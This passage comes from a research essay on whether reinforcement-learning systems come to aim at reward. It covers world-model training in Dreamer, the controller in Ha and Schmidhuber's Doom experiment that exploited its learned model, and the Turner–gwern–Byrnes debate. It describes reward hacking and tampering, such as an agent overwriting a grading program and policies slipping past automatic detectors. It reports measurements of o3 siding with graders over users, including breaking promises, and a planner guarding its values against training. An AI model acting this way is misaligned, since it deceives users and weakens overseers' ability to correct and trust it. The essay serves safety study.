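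*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer, which trained its policy without REINFORCE. The policy, model and critic were all neural networks, so training could calculate how a small change in an action would change all the predictions that followed, and adjust the policy in the direction that raised the predicted return. DDPG and SAC also follow a slope, but only the critic's slope at the current action, whereas Dreamer follows it through a whole chain of predictions.

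The sampled-behavior argument fails for this update even when applied to behavior imagined inside the model. If the predicted return rises with each extra newton of force, the robot learns to push the button with 6 newtons even though no imagined rollout has yet contained such a push.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, whose training formula can mix REINFORCE gradients with gradients backpropagated through the learned world model. The researchers tried different mixtures and found that REINFORCE worked much better for Atari games, while backpropagation through the model worked much better for controlling simulated robots, so they used each one alone where it worked better. DreamerV3 uses REINFORCE in all domains. *Dream to Fly* (2025) applies the same method to drones that steer by camera.

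Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), changed the update again. It raises the log-probability of each imagined action with a positive advantage and lowers it for each one with a negative advantage, ignoring the advantage's size. Pressing a button that gives a reward of ten million therefore gets no more credit per press than pressing one that gives a reward of ten. A penalty also pulls the policy toward a frozen copy that imitates human players.

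| Version | How it updates the policy | Can an action gain directly if no imagined rollout contains it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Slope of the predicted return | Yes, if predictions improve toward it |
| DreamerV2, Atari | REINFORCE on imagined actions | No |
| DreamerV2, robot control | Slope of the predicted return | Yes, if predictions improve toward it |
| DreamerV3 | REINFORCE on imagined actions | No |
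| Dreamer 4 | Sign of the advantage of imagined actions, plus a pull toward imitation | Only back toward its level in the imitation policy |

"Directly" again leaves out shared weights and probabilities having to add up to 1, and here also bonuses for randomness.

### Ten presses before the first one

Where Dreamer uses REINFORCE, the sampled-behavior argument holds only for imagined behavior. If no imagined rollout contains a press, the update has no term for pressing. But imagined rollouts are easy to generate, and one may contain a press long before the real robot has pressed anything.

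Suppose the robot has completed 10,000 real episodes without pressing the button, as was likely under its original policy. Its model has learned about the room from those episodes and about buttons from other rooms. Ten million imagined episodes that start in the room would then contain about ten presses, and the model's prediction alone would determine the reward for each. DreamerV2 imagines 2,500 rollouts per update, so it would reach ten million after 4,000 updates.

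Dreamer can also start imagined rollouts from any stored situation, including the robot's 1,000 real visits to the desk. If it picks stored situations at random, ten million rollouts contain about 18 presses.

These starting points have a larger effect than you would expect from the count. Under ordinary REINFORCE, the robot learned to stay away from the desk, so it had few chances to discover the button. Dreamer keeps the earlier visits in memory, so the policy continues to train on imagined rollouts from the desk after the robot has stopped going there. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 for pressing the button, and the policy updates after every rollout with a learning rate of 0.1. Pressing then becomes the usual action at the desk after about 116,000 imagined rollouts from there. Almost all of these rollouts come before the second press. Once the desk's value is close to 10, the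 updates also start to reinforce imagined walks to it.

The real DreamerV3 would explore more than this. Its policy takes 1 percent of its probability from a uniform distribution over all actions, so at a desk with two options, the probability of pressing never falls below half a percent. This minimum applies to real actions as well as imagined ones, and the real robot would press about once in 2,000 episodes. So the premise that the robot doesn't try the behavior early on would also be doubtful for this system.

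Imagination enlarges the effective support but leaves it limited. A ten-step strategy with a one-in-twenty chance at each step has about a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in ten million rollouts. The odds improve a lot if the robot's real experience includes situations partway through the strategy, because a rollout can then start from the ninth step and find the tenth, and the critic can pass the value back to earlier steps.

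Whether imagined presses reinforce pressing depends on the reward the model predicts for them. DreamerV3's reward predictor and critic output zero before training, because random initial outputs could produce large imaginary rewards and delay learning. If the model still predicts zero reward for the button after training on the robot's data, none of the 18 imagined presses reinforces pressing.

### A game without fireballs

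*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example of a policy that learned something true only in its model. The task was a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average score above 750 counts as solving the game.

"World Models" recorded 10,000 rounds of a video game played with random moves. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. Inside this predicted game, the paper then trained a controller with only 1,088 weights. It used an evolution strategy, so each altered version of the weights got credit only for what it did in its imagined rounds.

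In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing during some rounds. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. These movements don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller had access to the predictor's internal state, much like a player with access to the game engine's memory. It could look for movements that pushed that state toward a future without fireballs.

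They tried to fix this by making the imagined game less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how random each prediction is, and a trick that relies on one precise response from the model works less reliably when the response varies. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game for 100 rounds.

| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
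|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers had nearly perfect scores in the imagined game but did slightly worse than random moves in the real one. At 0.10, the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it didn't need a trick to survive. At 1.15, the real score beat the previous best of 820. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less, though it also took fewer risks.

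The remedy clearly helped, but Ha and Schmidhuber could only tell which temperature was best by testing the controllers in the real game. If a strategy does serious harm the first time it is used, the harm would happen during that test. They also proposed repeatedly collecting new data with the latest policy and retraining the model, which has the same limitation.

Like the overestimated movements in the Q-learning experiments, the fireball trick earned nothing in reality. But here the controller learned a whole sequence of moves that worked in the model, rather than choosing an action because of one bad estimate.

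### Diamonds in Minecraft

Developers train on imagined trajectories because it works. The first Dreamer averaged 823 points across 20 simulated control tasks after 5 million steps in the environment, while the best model-free competitor reached 786 after 100 million. With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialized methods on most of the benchmarks Hafner and colleagues tried, which covered over 150 tasks. They also found that more training on each real step predictably improved results, which gives developers a reason to use more imagination whenever they have the computing power.

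DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, a game in which a player must find or make a series of 12 items to obtain a diamond. It found diamonds in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, equivalent to about 100 days of play. PPO and two other established methods never found any. Hafner and colleagues simplified the game somewhat by letting the agent craft items with single actions and break blocks faster.

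DreamerV3 had 100 million real steps in which to find each item by chance, and training on imagined trajectories mainly let it learn more from every success. Its success therefore does not show that it learned to get diamonds before trying.

Dreamer 4 comes closer, because it learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of human players and never acted in the game during training. It first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards for 20 tasks, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the video-prediction model. Hafner and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 real episodes of an hour each.

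The agent trained on imagined trajectories made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of episodes, compared with 11 percent for an agent built on a general vision-language model that only imitated human players. It obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent of episodes, or about seven. An experienced human needs around 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get one. Imagination training improved on pure imitation at every milestone compared, with larger gains on harder ones.

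The rewards came from events in the recordings, so people had already done the things that Dreamer 4 learned to do. Its successes were therefore not untried actions in the sense used so far, but Dreamer 4 itself had never tried them. This can matter more for safety, because its policy was finished before it took its first real action, and developers had no early, clumsy attempts that could show them what it was learning.

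Human players who took control of the model's imagined game could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory lasted less than ten seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Hafner and colleagues used only ordinary recordings to train the model to predict events, leaving out the extra successful ones they used for imitation, because too many successes would have made its predictions optimistic.

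One experiment tested how well the model predicted the effects of actions in places where its training video had no action records. Hafner and colleagues trained it on video from Minecraft's ordinary world and from the Nether and the End, two regions that look very different from it, but included action records only for the ordinary world. On two measures of picture accuracy, the model still achieved 76 and 80 percent of the gain of a model trained with all the action records. When the training data included no video of the Nether, the model's predictions there were poor.

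A model can therefore learn from video what an action does in a new setting, without any record of someone taking that action there. Hafner and colleagues suggest training future models on general internet video. Such a model might predict quite well what happens when someone presses a button on a desk, even if its robot has never pressed one.

### Robots and language models in learned simulators

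Robot developers have the strongest practical reason to train in a learned simulator, since real trials are slow and can break things. *WoVR* (2026) shows that the problem from the Doom experiment remains. In one example, the simulator shows a robot arm picking up an object, but the same movements fail on the real robot. Training on that imagined success would have reinforced a grasp that doesn't work. *WoVR* regulates how the policy uses the simulator instead of assuming it is accurate.

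Another approach is to keep correcting the simulator. In *VLAW* (2026), a robot policy acts in the real environment, and the simulator can then generate imagined trajectories that branch off from a real one. The method improves the policy and the simulator in turn. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a similar system, World-VLA-Loop, which feeds recordings of the updated policy back to the simulator. Its developers do this because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the updated policy visits. Training moves the policy away from the behavior covered by the data that made the simulator reliable.

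For language-model agents, the simulator can be another language model that generates what a website or a computer terminal would return. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduces DreamGym, which trains agents with ordinary PPO or GRPO on purely synthetic experience. It also generates new variations of tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. After this synthetic training, developers can continue training the agent in the real environment. The paper proves a lower bound on how much the agent will improve in the real environment, assuming that each update changes the policy only a little.

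The GRPO update is unchanged here and still credits only what the agent wrote. But the agent might write a command that overwrites the grading program, and the simulator might then output a message that all tests have passed. Depending on how the reward works, training could reinforce tampering even though no real grading program has changed. A simulator built from a language model has been trained on text about such tricks, so it may predict their results fairly well.

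How success is judged in an imagined attempt therefore matters. *From Word to World* (2025) compared agents that imitated 1,000 successful real trajectories with agents that imitated 1,000 successful imagined ones, and found the imagined data competitive. The world model's own prediction determined which imagined trajectories counted as successful. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) instead proposes fixed programmatic checks on the simulated state. These checks can rule out some false successes, but the state they check is still simulated.

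Some methods also search through imagined trajectories. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, describes WebSynthesis, which runs a tree search through imagined websites and trains an agent to imitate the successful paths and the recoveries from mistakes. On a web-browsing benchmark, this agent performed as well as one trained on a similar amount of real data.

A single model can also be both the agent and the simulator. Murphy compares Dreamer 4 with language models, which also learn first from a large body of human data and then improve on text they generate themselves, except that a language model is both the policy and the world model. *EnvACE* (2026) has the agent rehearse by writing the environment's responses itself, and trains on those responses as part of the agent's trajectories. If the reward favored convenient responses over accurate ones, the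 agent could learn to expect its plans to work when they wouldn't.

### What imagination does to safety

Training on imagined trajectories removes the need to try an extreme strategy for real first. It also makes Turner's advice to keep the reward button out of the system's reach less effective. Locking the button in a cabinet prevents real presses, but the policy can still practice pressing an imagined button if the model predicts an open cabinet.

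The same property can help developers. Hafner and colleagues motivate Dreamer 4 partly by safety, because letting a half-trained robot act in the physical world is often dangerous. If the robot knocks over a heavy shelf in imagination, nobody gets hurt. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) suggests that simulated bad experiences might also teach an agent what to avoid in practice.

Developers could also use the model as an early warning. Dreamer 4's imagined trajectories can be turned back into video, so developers could check them for rollouts in which the robot walks to the desk and presses the button. Robot researchers already use models in a similar way to test policies. *RxBrain* (2026) describes Ctrl-World, a system that evaluates long sequences of robot behavior in imagination.

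Once developers find the imagined presses, they can penalize them by replacing the predicted reward of 10 with −10. At the same learning rate as before, a single penalized imagined press makes pressing at the desk about seven times rarer. REINFORCE in the real world can't apply this penalty until a real press happens. Developers can also start rollouts at the desk and make the imagined robot press, to find out what the model predicts.

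This works only if someone recognizes the dangerous rollouts among millions of harmless ones. An automatic detector would have to check most of the rollouts, and a policy trained against it may find ones that it misses, just as the Doom controller found movements that made fireballs disappear. The model may also correctly predict the reward for pressing but not the harm that follows, particularly if the harm appears after the 16 imagined steps.

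If nothing in the model's data resembles the button, the model will probably predict no reward for pressing it. The robot then won't learn to press the button from imagined trajectories, and people won't be able to tell from them that it might. But the model can also wrongly predict a reward in situations its data doesn't cover. *Organizing Experience* notes that rollouts from a wrong model can reach states that match nothing in the real world. Training then selects whichever of those states has the highest predicted reward.

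If a model's predictions are accurate enough to alert developers to the danger of the button, training on those predictions can also lead the robot to press it. Which happens first depends largely on the order of work. If developers check the predictions for dangerous actions before training the policy on them, they can correct the rewards in time. If they train first and look at the robot's behavior afterwards, the policy may have practiced the press thousands of times in imagined trajectories before the robot first presses the real button.

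## Whether the algorithm decides if a system aims at reward

A robot that has practiced pressing a button in imagination is an exception to the claim that untried behavior is not reinforced. This does not necessarily make it a reward optimizer, meaning a system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and a reward optimizer need not be such an exception. People often confuse the two because the sampled-behavior argument and the claim that trained systems don't aim at reward come from the same essay.

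Suppose a robot trained with REINFORCE tidies to get points, and each point strengthens that motive. After training, someone shows it a switch that adds points without any tidying, and it flips the switch. Training produced a reward optimizer even though it reinforced only actions the robot had taken.

A second robot trains in a learned model, which predicts that a broom would clear the floor faster. The updates make sweeping more likely before the robot has ever touched a broom. If someone then offers it points for leaving the floor dirty, it may well keep sweeping. So the robot aims at clean floors rather than points, even though training reinforced an action it had never tried.

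### How a motive spreads

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits through training with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads when it goes along with having more offspring. In training, reward takes the place of offspring. In the simplest case, a trait that is either present or absent spreads in proportion to its covariance with reward,

$$p(1-p)\,(\bar R_{\text{with}}-\bar R_{\text{without}})$$

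where $p$ is the share of samples that display the trait, and the bracket is the difference in average reward between samples with and without it.

If the robot thinks about points in 10 percent of its episodes and averages a reward of 0.8 in those and 0.6 in the rest, the covariance between thinking about points and reward is 0.018, and thinking about points becomes more common. If it never thinks about points, the covariance is zero, even if such thoughts would increase its reward.

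The paper illustrates this by using GRPO to train a small policy stored in a table. Traits that accompanied reward became more common, and those that accompanied failure became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change, but this is nearly true by definition in a table. It may not hold in the robot's network, where weights are shared, because a general drive for reward could grow from zero while the robot was only tidying.

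*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* also argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. But a robot can think about reward while it picks up socks, without trying anything extreme.

Paul Christiano's reason for expecting reward optimizers relies on this kind of ordinary selection. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor the first approach over time.

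Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. For example, if reaching a goal always brings reward and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who mainly care about it. He still expects generally intelligent systems to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, as many people seem to.

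Turner's answer works only while the red object and the reward stay together. When they separate, the policy that follows reward scores higher. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, pointed out that the higher score still might not determine which policy training produces, because other influences, such as regularization (a pressure toward simpler or smaller weights), can favor the lower-scoring policy.

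### Does a planner pursue the reward or its own estimates?

Turner's 2023 scope note restricts the essay to model-free policy gradients. The pseudonymous machine learning writer gwern had objected that the essay's main claim is false for systems that plan. In the exchange that followed, Turner agreed that a system that searches exhaustively over an explicit reward does optimize that reward. The two still disagreed about AlphaZero.

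gwern's argument begins with what happens when tree search runs long enough. The tree eventually contains every possible continuation to the end of the game, where the rules give the true result. Any errors in the network's estimates of unfinished positions then wash out, so the search chooses by true reward.

Turner doesn't dispute the limit, but he says that AlphaZero is usually far from it and relies mostly on a learned evaluator. He therefore thinks the trained system may pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger. If the system chose its moves mainly by searching directly on the reward, he would agree that reward is its target.

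The depth of the search can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot has a perfect simulator of the room, but looks only one step ahead and then uses its network to estimate the value of the resulting situation. The network has learned from real desk visits, nearly all of which ended with no reward, so it values the desk at 0.0001. Tidying is worth 1, so the robot tidies. If the robot looks two steps ahead, with the same network, reward and room, the simulator returns a reward of 10 for pressing, and the robot walks to the desk.

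gwern's next step is to describe the network as a cache, a store of results that saves the search from computing them again. Adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes, so on this view the network is no reason to say that AlphaZero pursues something other than reward.

Comparing the network to a cache works well for positions that resemble those the system has searched or played many times. But an ordinary cache returns only answers that have already been computed, while the network also outputs a value for positions that no search has examined. That value is a guess based on other positions, and it can track captured pieces or how tidy a floor is.

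gwern accepts that the network can be wrong and argues that learning and further search will correct it, because its estimates come from the reward in the first place. "The dog wags the tail, sooner or later," he wrote. For AlphaZero this is plausible, since it can play as many games as its developers can afford and a lost game costs nothing. The robot's estimate for the desk gets no such correction until it presses the button or searches far enough to see what pressing brings.

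Byrnes's objection to this last step is the most persuasive, at least for systems outside games. A planner usually scores possible futures with a learned value function, and AlphaZero's search reaches the actual result only when the game is almost over. Byrnes therefore describes such a planner as trying to maximize the learned values. He can't imagine a reward function that could directly score a vague idea like inventing a new kind of microscope, but a learned value function could.

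Byrnes doubts that enough training will make the learned values approach the true reward in a system acting in the real world, where conditions keep changing, there are far too many actions to try, and some mistakes are permanent. gwern himself expects most agents trained on problems harder than the board game Othello to stop short of full convergence, although he said so in a discussion of how much they would remember about the world.

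Board games offer some evidence for gwern's side. Tree-search programs that are ahead in Go or chess often give up territory or pieces to make a win more likely, and take big risks when they are behind. The search counts only wins, so it overrides habits like collecting territory when those would lower the chance of winning. This is good evidence that AlphaZero doesn't aim at capturing pieces, but it can't show whether AlphaZero aims at winning or at the reward signal, because the two always coincide in these games.

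gwern imagined a version of Othello in which they wouldn't coincide in any useful way. On the first turn, the player can press a button labeled "win." An agent trained to perfection would press it and learn nothing else about Othello. A search with the button in its simulator would also find it in one move. But the real AlphaZero's simulator contains only the board and the rules. It doesn't contain the computer that records the score, so no amount of search could produce a plan to tamper with that computer.

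### Where they disagree about facts and where about words

The disagreement is partly about what counts as optimizing reward. In mathematics, optimization usually means selecting the best available option by some criterion. By that definition, a program that draws ten answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward score is optimizing reward, though nobody would attribute a goal to the language model for that reason. Turner's definition concerns what the trained system chooses when the action that earns the most reward differs from the one that does the task. gwern is mostly talking about the end result of the whole process of search and learning.

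Chris van Merwijk thought that some of Turner's other claims were also about terminology. Turner denied that a reward function is an objective at all. Van Merwijk had cowritten *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained system's goals can differ from its training objective. He replied that the paper already treated reward as a process that reinforces what the system computes, and that calling it an objective changes nothing about how training works. Turner was slightly persuaded but mostly kept his view.

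"Reward" is ambiguous too. In a discussion of a later essay, Byrnes described an AI rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The AI might take over its own reward signal and set it to infinity, or it might leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise forever under threat of death. Both AIs would collect a great deal of reward, but only the first would tamper with the reward signal.

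The factual disagreement is about how much of a planner's behavior comes from search that reaches explicit rewards, and how quickly experience corrects the learned values that determine the rest. Researchers could partly measure this for AlphaZero by changing the reward written into the rules, leaving the trained network alone, and counting how many of its moves change at different search lengths. If most moves changed immediately, run-time search on explicit reward would be determining most of its behavior. If they changed only after retraining, Turner's description would fit better. The chess program with a new reward for exposing its king would probably change few moves until further training had corrected the old values.

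### Planning to keep the values it has

Foresight can also lead a system to avoid reward. Byrnes considers a system whose early rewards nearly always came with completing the task. It might come to want task completion, reward, or both, and he finds it hard to predict which. If it mostly wants task completion and has become capable and aware of its situation, it may deliberately avoid experiences that would make it want something else.

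Pressing the button would be such an experience for the robot. It can predict that one press will lead to more presses and fewer tidy rooms. Given this prediction, it will plan to avoid the desk if its value function favors tidy rooms, but it will plan to go there if it scores imagined futures by predicted reward.

Jacob Cannell, another commenter, found the cautious robot hard to believe. He argued that a system that can foresee the effects of its own training can surely foresee the reward, and that a sensible planner would pursue it. Turner replied that people recognized vices as self-reinforcing habits long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain. A system could likewise learn that an activity changes those who take it up, and avoid it. People do this with drugs, though not reliably. Cannell is right that foresight alone doesn't produce the caution, since the system must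 already value something else more than reward.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, added that a system that hasn't explored everything may settle on goals other than reward before training converges, even if it didn't avoid anything on purpose.

Byrnes said he would have limited the essay to a specific class of model-based algorithms that includes how people learn during their lives, and would have claimed only that such systems won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. Christiano wrote that such a limit "would be a huge caveat" if it excluded both policy gradients and model-based control as people have actually used it.

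Turner's later scope note focuses the argument on policy gradients again, so Christiano's worry doesn't apply to this version. It depends on updates crediting only what the system did, and we can infer little from that about a planner's values. Byrnes's version instead depends on a capable planner protecting values it already has.

### A network that learns to plan

gwern also attacked the essay from the other side. Even if the training algorithm is a plain policy gradient, he argued, the network it trains may itself learn to plan for reward. He illustrated this with a choice between two slot machines, known as a two-armed bandit.

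Suppose the left arm of a two-armed bandit gives a reward two thirds of the time and the right arm one third. REINFORCE trains a network that has no input and no memory, only a logit for each arm, until it picks left 99 percent of the time. If the reward probabilities are then swapped, the network keeps picking left 99 percent of the time as long as its weights stay frozen. If training resumes with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 1,600 updates before the network becomes more likely to pick right.

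The same algorithm can also train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network's input is the history of its choices and rewards. During training, the payouts swap at rare, unpredictable times. The developers then freeze the weights.

A network that has learned this task well will behave as if it kept track of the odds that a swap has happened. Suppose the history makes it 95 percent likely that left is still the better arm, so the odds of a swap are 1 to 19. A failure on the left is twice as likely after a swap as before one, so each failure doubles those odds:

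| Failures in a row on the left | Odds that the arms have swapped | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | Left |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | Left |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | Left |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | Left |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | Left |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | Right |

The network switches after the fifth failure without any change to its weights. REINFORCE credited only the pulls the network made in training, but it produced a network that responds to new rewards by itself. gwern concludes that whether the outer algorithm is model-free doesn't determine whether the trained system optimizes reward.

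This example shows that we can't conclude a system doesn't pursue reward just because a model-free algorithm trained it. It is weaker evidence about what other networks will pursue, because this network's only information about success is the reward in its input. If someone fed it false rewards, it would have to follow them. A robot that also sees the room could learn to follow the state of the floor instead.

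Switching arms doesn't prove that the network plans, either. gwern notes that developers could replace the network with a one-line rule that switches after enough failures and uses a tiny fraction of the computation. The rule would do about as well without representing anything about the future.

Richer environments give better evidence of planning. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, 2026) used model-free reinforcement learning to train recurrent agents to search for food in randomly generated arenas. The agents learned to explore systematically, remember food patches and, implicitly, plan ahead. The researchers needed analysis tools from neuroscience to detect this. Finding food brought reward in every arena, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would choose food or reward if they could have only one.

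gwern appealed to evolution as well: it cannot plan, yet it produced people who can, and who may sit down at a Go board wanting to win. Turner used evolution to argue that a selection process needn't produce a system that wants what the process selects for. Both are right. Evolution shows that a blind process can produce planners, and that those planners may pursue something other than the quantity that selected them.

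### Tests during o3's training

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically as long as the developers and the grader agree. Telling the model in its prompt that they disagree doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize a test and give the answer the evaluator seems to want. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned two copies of each version on made-up documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other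 copy's implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late model's usual rate was already close to 87 percent. Its behavior changed when the documents claimed that graders reward honesty. It then nearly always kept its promise, even though the same documents said the leadership preferred completion. For the early model, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its usual level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because all the documents discuss honesty, which makes it more prominent. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative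 than either rate alone.

They found a similar trend on 14 coding evaluations that used harmless preferences, such as whether to write strings in double quotes. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, its preferences changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have increased the model's sensitivity to graders in particular, though the amount varied by evaluation.

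Training another model to cheat on tests made the effect much larger. When the documents reversed the grader's preferences, the behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 percentage points on average, while that of a version others had trained to cheat shifted by 86 points.

These results are a serious problem for the claim that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce systems that aim at reward. They are consistent with the claim that untried behavior is not reinforced, because a model can finish a task, guess what a grader checks or break a promise in ordinary samples. OpenAI hasn't published the update rule for this run, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trend is due to policy gradients.

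Højmark and colleagues measure something slightly different from what Turner defined. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. Turner's reward optimizer must reliably choose reward over the task, but doesn't have to represent reward at all. In one transcript that meets his description almost exactly, a user asked for an odd number, data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 set the user's request aside. But the researchers picked that example by hand, so it doesn't show how reliably the model would do this.

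The test also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. A model may pay attention to graders on tasks that resemble its training but ignore them in ordinary conversation.

In a first attempt to replicate the finding in another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was a training-course project on one model, so it doesn't cast much doubt on the o3 result, but it does suggest that this kind of training won't always make a model more reward-seeking.

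### Why more varied training might favor reward-seeking

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favor widely useful ways of thinking because it reinforces them in more situations, a possibility Turner had raised in 2022. For example, asking what the grader will reward might help a little with every task, while a habit of looking for missing brackets helps with one kind.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, turns the idea into a toy model. Every attempt at a task uses either reward-seeking reasoning or a habit specific to that task. Each approach has its own success rate, which rises faster the more that approach is used, and both can eventually reach 100%. With a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a higher success rate and the habit doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win without a head start if it improves fast enough.

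With many tasks, what the model learns on one partly transfers to the others. A simplified calculation shows why the number of tasks matters. Let $p$ be the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, $g$ its advantage in success rate, $N$ the number of tasks, and $c$ the fraction of each update that transfers to every other task. One round of updates changes the log-odds of reward-seeking by

$$\eta\,p(1-p)\,g\,\left[1+c(N-1)\right]$$

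Suppose reward-seeking starts at 1 percent of attempts and the learning rate is 0.1. For the first 1,000 rounds, reward-seeking succeeds 20 percentage points more often than the habits. After that, the habits are just as good. On a single task, reward-seeking rises only to 1.2 percent before its advantage disappears. If a tenth of each update transfers between tasks, it needs about 45 tasks to reach half of all attempts within those 1,000 rounds. If it starts at 0.1 percent, it needs about 500.

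Making the reasoning ten times rarer raises the required number of tasks roughly tenfold. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relationship, close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. In its simulations with less uniform tasks, increasing variety also favored reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the habits.

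The weak point is the assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than the habits do. If the habits transferred equally well in the simplified calculation, they would catch up sooner, and adding tasks would no longer help reward-seeking. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic is useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another wanted the calculation to include the effort each approach takes, because thinking about the grader may be wasted effort if the system still has to do the task.

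The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. It divides attempts into two clean categories and adds transfer linearly. It also assumes that getting better at a task through habit doesn't help with reward-seeking attempts at the same task. Dropping that last assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win. The equations, like the exact gradient, describe average changes, so they leave out the chance that reward-seeking reasoning is too rare to appear in the samples.

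*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The framework is meant to provide a shared basis for testing arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative, and to help developers address the causes of misaligned traits. The researchers have checked it on real language models in several kinds of reinforcement learning, which gives the general approach better support than a toy model has. Even if the framework correctly accounts for a trait's growth, someone still has to measure how useful and how transferable reward-seeking is in a particular training run.

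*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that would help with this. Researchers would first train a language model to use reward-seeking reasoning at a known rate, on tasks where they have measured the advantage of that reasoning. They would then run reinforcement learning on single tasks and on increasingly large sets of tasks, to see whether a lower starting rate is enough when there are more tasks.

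### Will future systems be planners?

Byrnes and Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who works on AI safety, expect the most capable future systems to learn a model of the world and plan with it. Their main precedent is people, who can carry out a complicated plan correctly the first time, as with the first moon landing, after relatively little experience and with infrequent rewards. Byrnes thinks nobody has yet invented reinforcement learning algorithms that can do this, but that human learning proves they are possible with a modest amount of computation.

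gwern's reason is efficiency. A planner can evaluate a situation before experiencing it and can change its behavior as soon as it hears that something has moved, whereas a model-free learner needs new trials. In Go, AlphaZero and MuZero outperform every model-free program he knows of.

Herd and Byrnes agree about planning but draw different conclusions about reward. Herd thinks that people do optimize for reward, but badly. People sacrifice themselves for others, and most say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulates a perfect life. Herd's explanation is that people estimate future reward crudely, by imagining a few vivid outcomes, such as the suffering of an abandoned family, and roughly averaging them. On this view, a more capable planner would make fewer such errors and pursue reward more strictly, unless its designers took great care to prevent it.

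Byrnes would say that a person who refuses the machine is following learned values, and that better planning would serve those values more effectively. Both accounts fit the refusal, so human behavior doesn't settle the question. They differ about a planner that is certain, and correct, that the machine would bring more reward. Herd expects such a planner to be drawn to the machine, while Byrnes expects its response to depend on what it has come to value.

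There are also reasons to doubt that future systems will need an explicit planner. Language models have become highly capable through pretraining and reinforcement learning, mostly without a planner as far as is publicly known. DeepSeek tried to add tree search to R1, but the attempt failed. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton have written that learning from human text reduced the need for world models, value functions and exploration. They regard this as a limitation that future systems should overcome, but it helps explain why developers have managed without these components for so long.

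In the exchange with gwern, another participant argued that planning loses much of its advantage when value estimates are inaccurate, when opponents can exploit them, or when computing power is limited. gwern answered that model-free systems have the same weaknesses, often worse, and that policy gradients need a lot of samples. gwern is probably right about Go, where the rules provide a perfect simulator. But in a company or a laboratory, a planner first needs a decent model of what other people will do.

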